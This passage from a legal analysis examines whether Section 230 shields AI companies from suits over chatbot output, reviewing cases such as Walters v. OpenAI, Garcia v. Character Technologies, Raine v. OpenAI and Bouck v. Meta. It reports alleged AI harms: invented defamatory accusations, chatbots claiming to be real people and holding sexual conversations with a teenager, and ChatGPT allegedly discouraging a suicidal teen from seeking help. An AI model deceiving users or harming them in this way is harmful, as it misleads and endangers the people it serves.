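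Replying to a commenter on her article, Miers said that the "remixing" point was not her strongest and that she preferred the argument that the user who writes the query creates the content. By 2026 she was a law professor and had changed her mind about whether Section 230 protects chatbots. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing", which makes the companies at least partial creators and puts them outside Section 230. She now wants a new immunity designed for generative AI.

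Others still defend something like her original position. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* argues that language models mostly transform or echo information from elsewhere. The institute concedes Volokh's point that people who remix words get no absolute protection, and relies instead on the "spirit" of the law.

In a paper that Brown quotes, Goldman suggests a middle position, in which the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators, a hybrid status without clear legal precedent". Many outputs probably are created this way. This does not obviously help the companies, though, because someone who is responsible only "in part" is still an information content provider. A company would have to show that its share of the work had nothing to do with what made the output unlawful.

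### One accusation, four kinds of output

The arguments look quite different depending on how the accusation against Walters came to appear on the screen, though both sides tend to treat all of ChatGPT's output alike.

Suppose a newspaper had falsely reported that SAF was suing Walters for embezzlement, and a chatbot, asked about him, quoted the report word for word with a link. The newspaper would be another information content provider, so Section 230 should protect the AI company. Even the lawyer for the *Gonzalez* family conceded that a search engine is not liable for quoting a page that calls someone a shoplifter. But language models also invent quotations, and this argument does not cover those because no one else wrote them.

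Now suppose the chatbot summarised the newspaper's report in its own words. The company's system would have written every sentence, which supports the case against protection if "creation" simply means composing text. But the accusation would still be the newspaper's, and the material contribution test depends on who supplied whatever makes the content unlawful. Volokh accepts that an accurate summary "may still be immune". The statute also supports protection, since it counts software that can "digest" content among the tools a protected service may provide.

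It can be hard to decide whether a summary is accurate. If the newspaper had reported that Walters was sued and cleared, and the summary left out "cleared", the omission would be the company's contribution, like the editor's deleted "not" in *Roommates.com*. Courts would have to compare the two texts, which they might not be able to do on a motion to dismiss in close cases.

The argument that users create the content is strongest when they dictate it. If Riehl had typed "write a press release saying that Mark Walters embezzled money from SAF", he would have supplied the accusation and ChatGPT would have supplied only the wording. This resembles a forum owner rewriting an already false post in livelier language. But if ChatGPT had added an amount, a date and a bank account, it would have created those details itself.

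In the R Street Institute's Tony Danza example, the user asked for a libel without specifying the lie, and the model generated the false claim about Danza. Goldman's idea of co-creators fits this case well, and both co-creators could be responsible under Section 230's words "in part". Judges have begun to face similar mixed authorship in suits over advertisements that a platform's AI tools helped to write.

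Walters's case is the hardest to reconcile with protection. Riehl's prompts did not mention Walters or embezzlement until ChatGPT had brought them up, and the linked complaint accused neither Walters nor anyone else of stealing from SAF. The search-engine cases do not justify protecting such output. In *O'Kroley*, all the words in the snippet came from the page that Google was showing, and *Obado* protected autocomplete because other people had already made the connection. Nobody had connected Walters with embezzling from SAF before ChatGPT did. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* makes the same distinction, arguing that the "remix" defence should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist before the chatbot produced it.

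The remaining argument is that Riehl created the content by asking for it. He kept pressing after ChatGPT responded that it could not open the link, which mattered a good deal to whether he could reasonably believe the answer. But that does not make him the author of an accusation he neither requested nor expected. ChatGPT had given him an accurate summary earlier that day when he pasted in the text, so the same user got outputs from nearly opposite ends of the scale while pursuing the same purpose.

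In a December 2023 briefing on generative AI, the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service concluded that Section 230 might apply differently to different products and legal claims. This was a prediction based on the statute and older cases, because no court had yet decided the question.

### *Anderson v. TikTok*

In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, gave opponents of protection a new argument. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended her a video of the challenge. Her mother sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230 because other users had made the videos.

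The Third Circuit revived much of the suit against TikTok. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Third Circuit concluded that if TikTok's recommendations are its own speech under the First Amendment, they are not information provided by "another" under Section 230.

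If choosing someone else's video is the company's own speech, as *Anderson* held, composing a new sentence must be too. On this reasoning, Section 230 would not have protected OpenAI for the accusation against Walters, and a court could reach that result without the material contribution test. *Anderson* also makes it harder for AI companies to claim both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity for their chatbots' output, because the more a company insists that the output is its own expression, the harder it becomes to attribute it to somebody else.

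Taken literally, though, the reasoning could remove protection even from the chatbot that quotes a newspaper accurately, because its software chose which article to quote. But the Third Circuit suggested that TikTok might have had a better defence if Nylah had found the video by searching for it, and an article that a chatbot retrieves in answer to a question looks more like a search result than an unprompted recommendation.

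*Anderson* binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, and it conflicts with the Second Circuit's 2019 ruling on Facebook's algorithms. The Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters, protected recommendations in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) and took the same view in *Doe v. Facebook*, the Instagram trafficking case. But a court that rejects *Anderson* can still deny protection to an accusation a chatbot invented, because that accusation, unlike a recommended video, has no other author.

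## What AI companies have argued in court and what judges have decided

Most lawsuits over chatbots have gone ahead without arguments about Section 230. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (April 2026) describes judges applying ordinary product liability, negligence and defamation law to these cases. But OpenAI has claimed Section 230 protection for ChatGPT, and judges in California have ruled on whether Meta can rely on it for advertisements that its AI tools allegedly helped to make.

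### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power. Some of her allegations concern what the chatbots wrote, including sexual conversations with a child and remarks about suicide. Others concern the app's design. She alleges that it did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, and gave its characters human habits such as stuttering. Many characters insisted that they were real people.

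The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the chatbots' output, and that product liability law does not apply because the app is a service. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She said the defendants had compared the app to video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) express anything.

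Conway held that, for product liability, the app counts as a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in it, but not where they arise from the "ideas or expressions" it conveys. She also held that the defendants plausibly owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

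Conway's 49-page order in *Garcia* never mentions Section 230, though people sometimes cite it as a ruling that the law does not protect chatbots. The defence that Conway left open was the First Amendment. Quinn Emanuel's summary correctly treats the case as one about design, but it says the court declined to resolve defences "premised on treating the defendants as publishers", which could be misread as a reference to Section 230.

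In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman suggests that the defendants relied on their users' rights to avoid saying who publishes the output, so they could still deny being publishers in a later defamation suit. A Section 230 defense would have required them to name someone else who provided the words. Users were probably the best candidates because they can create custom characters on the app, but Garcia alleged that even those characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

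Goldman thinks the ruling is badly wrong. He argues that strings of words are speech by definition, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. He seems right about the first point, although Conway left herself room to change her mind. The second is only partly right, because some defects, such as a missing age check, are easy to separate from a chatbot's words. Others, such as a chatbot's insistence that it is human, consist of words. Courts would have the same trouble separating defects from words under Section 230 when deciding whether a claim resembles the one over Snapchat's speed filter.

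Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal at that point, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle a group of lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including Garcia's. AI Productivity notes that a settlement sets no precedent.

### OpenAI's defence in *Raine*

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that nobody had yet invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases. That changed on 25 November 2025, when OpenAI responded to a wrongful-death suit in California by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help, helped with a suicide note and gave him advice about a method, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*.

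OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also says that he broke OpenAI's rules and got around its safety measures.

OpenAI also argued that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss. This confirmed, at least for OpenAI, Hawley's suspicion that companies might claim in court a protection they had disclaimed before the Senate.

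The filing is weaker evidence of OpenAI's confidence in the argument, because defendants usually list every defence they might want in their answer to a complaint and risk losing any they leave out. The argument also looks difficult on the facts alleged. OpenAI would have to show that someone else provided the messages that discouraged Raine from seeking help, but a teenager who asks a chatbot for advice does not provide the advice it gives.

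In January 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', despite one plaintiffs' lawyer's objections (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). The National Law Review lists Section 230 among the arguments AI companies may make in such cases, so one judge's ruling on that defence could affect many families.

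OpenAI also faces suits in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt one alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and himself. That ruling concerned overlap with the California state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 the two sides were still arguing over dismissal, and the widow attacked OpenAI's reliance on the First Amendment in her reply (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

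### False accusations by Google's AI

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results, and sued Google for defamation in March 2025.

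Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited in its AI Overview contained the accusation. If that is true, Google cannot attribute the accusation to those pages, and the links only made it more believable. Otherwise, Google might have a better Section 230 argument than OpenAI had in *Walters*, because an AI Overview summarises web pages and links to them.

Wolf River also has a stronger defamation case than Walters did. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses, including a cancelled $150,000 contract. Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

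It is unclear whether Google has raised Section 230 against Wolf River. The main ruling so far was about which court should hear the case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI tools that contained false claims about him, including that he had raped a minor, shot a man and joined the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot, and they settled in August 2025 without a ruling on Section 230.

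On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams rejected Google's three arguments for dismissing *Starbuck v. Google* (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck did not adequately allege damages, publication to other people, or "actual malice" (knowing or reckless falsehood). For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that an AI output can be defamatory. The opinion does not mention Section 230.

Google had relied on *Walters*. Adams answered that the Georgia court decided that case on evidence, including the warnings Riehl had seen, whereas she had no evidence about what Google's users saw. Starbuck also alleged that he had warned Google. Its legal department received two letters from him, the second on 12 August 2025, two days before the earliest output in the lawsuit.

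If Section 230 applied, Google could ignore those letters without losing protection under *Zeran*, whereas in an ordinary defamation case, ignoring warnings gives the plaintiff evidence of fault. Google's failure to raise Section 230 is therefore a little more surprising than OpenAI's in *Walters*, although a defendant can generally still plead a defence that it left out of a motion to dismiss. In *Can AI Libel You?*, which discusses the case, Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 would not protect Google anyway.

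Starbuck's victory was modest, because Delaware lets a claim proceed if success is possible, a lower standard than in federal court, and Adams applied it generously. Citing the AI's own output, Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he called unreliable. Adams accepted that the system might be able to track its users and understand its own design, so she let both allegations stand. That is hard to believe of a chatbot, and Starbuck will need much better evidence later. Claims Journal (2026) fairly reported that she had "punted" on the novel questions about AI.

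### Advertisements that Meta's AI helped to write

On 24 March 2026 Judge Seeborg decided two cases that did depend on Section 230. In both, scammers had advertised "pump-and-dump" schemes on Meta's platforms, in which they persuade people to buy a cheap stock and then sell their own shares at the inflated price. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* quotes both rulings at length.

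In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that adds AI-generated text and images to an advertiser's message. In Seeborg's example, an advertiser wants to promise astronomical weekly returns, and the tool produces a batch of advertisements with extra wording and pictures. He agreed that the tool would not have written such things without the scammers, but said "that language is still the creation of Meta". Section 230 therefore did not justify dismissing the suit.

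In *Suddeth v. Meta*, scammers had run advertisements that used the plaintiffs' likenesses to suggest that they endorsed investments. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred these claims, because the scammers alone had chosen the likenesses and the false statements, and Meta's tools for distributing them were content-neutral. He followed *Dyroff*, the Ninth Circuit's decision protecting recommendations.

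The same judge thus reached opposite results on the same day about similar frauds on Meta's platforms. The difference was whether the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written part of the advertisement. This distinction fits the material contribution test and also gives future plaintiffs a reason to allege that AI helped write whatever harmed them. Opponents of S.1993 had predicted such allegations if the bill passed. *Bouck* suggests that they can work under existing law too, though the plaintiffs in that case had to tie the AI to the false statements, which the bill would not have required.

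Goldman says one could read *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 does not cover any new material a model generates, but that reading may be too broad. Seeborg relied on the allegation that Meta's tool had generated "some of the false statements" that deceived the investors. If the tool had only corrected a scammer's grammar, *Roommates.com* would still support protection. His own example is less clear, because the advertiser supplies the dishonest promise and the tool elaborates on it.

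Seeborg drew on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. The judge there had accepted that Meta could lose protection by optimising an advertisement's appearance to attract more engagement. This reasoning is harder to reconcile with *Roommates.com* than *Bouck* is, because improving content in general is not supposed to be enough to lose protection.

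In *Ryan v. X* (2024), a California federal court held that Section 230 protected X from claims over suspended accounts, even though the company used AI in its moderation. That AI did not write content, but if it had counted as generative, S.1993 could have changed the result by leaving X with only the good-faith protection in Section 230(c)(2)(A).

Meta still won *Bouck*. It argued in a second motion that if it had helped write the advertisements, the investors were suing it over false statements that led them to buy securities. A 1998 federal law, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, blocks many such suits under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on 11 June. The investors had said that Meta's statements pushed them into the scam but were not material to their decision to buy. He held that "both cannot be true". In July another judge dismissed two similar suits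 against Meta for the same reason.

The investors could in theory sue under federal securities law, but Goldman doubts that they will, because such claims are difficult to plead.

### What the rulings settle

*Garcia*, *Starbuck* and the March ruling in *Bouck* all decided motions to dismiss, so they did not settle the facts. Nobody has yet proved that Meta's tool wrote the false statements in *Bouck*, and probably nobody will after the June dismissal.

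A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss can usually make the same argument again once the parties have gathered evidence. Under *California v. Meta*, a defendant in the Ninth Circuit normally cannot appeal the denial of Section 230 immunity immediately. When a judge grants the motion, the ruling can end the case, as in *Suddeth*, though the plaintiff may be able to amend the complaint or appeal.

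Trial judges' rulings also do not bind other courts. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that the Ninth Circuit may never affirm *Bouck*. The June dismissal makes review less likely because Meta has no reason to appeal a case it won.

As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects chatbot output, and no trial court appears to have done so in a final judgment.

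| Case | AI's alleged role | Section 230 raised? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Invented an accusation | Apparently not | OpenAI won on defamation law |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Harmful conversations with a teenager | No | Most claims survived; settlement |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Harmful conversations with a teenager | Yes | No known ruling on the defence |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Invented a lawsuit in a search summary | Unclear | Returned to state court |
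| *Starbuck v. Google* | Invented accusations | Not in the motion to dismiss | Motion denied |
| *Forrest v. Meta* | Optimised scam advertisements | Yes, unsuccessfully | Survived a motion to dismiss |
| *Ryan v. X* | Moderated content | Yes, successfully | Claims over suspensions barred |
| *Bouck v. Meta* | Wrote part of scam advertisements | Yes, unsuccessfully | Meta won on securities law |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* | Amplified scam advertisements | Yes, successfully | Dismissed |

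Meta lost its Section 230 argument in *Bouck* but won the case less than three months later. A company without Section 230 immunity can still defeat a claim on other grounds, but it may take longer. OpenAI took almost two years to win *Walters*.
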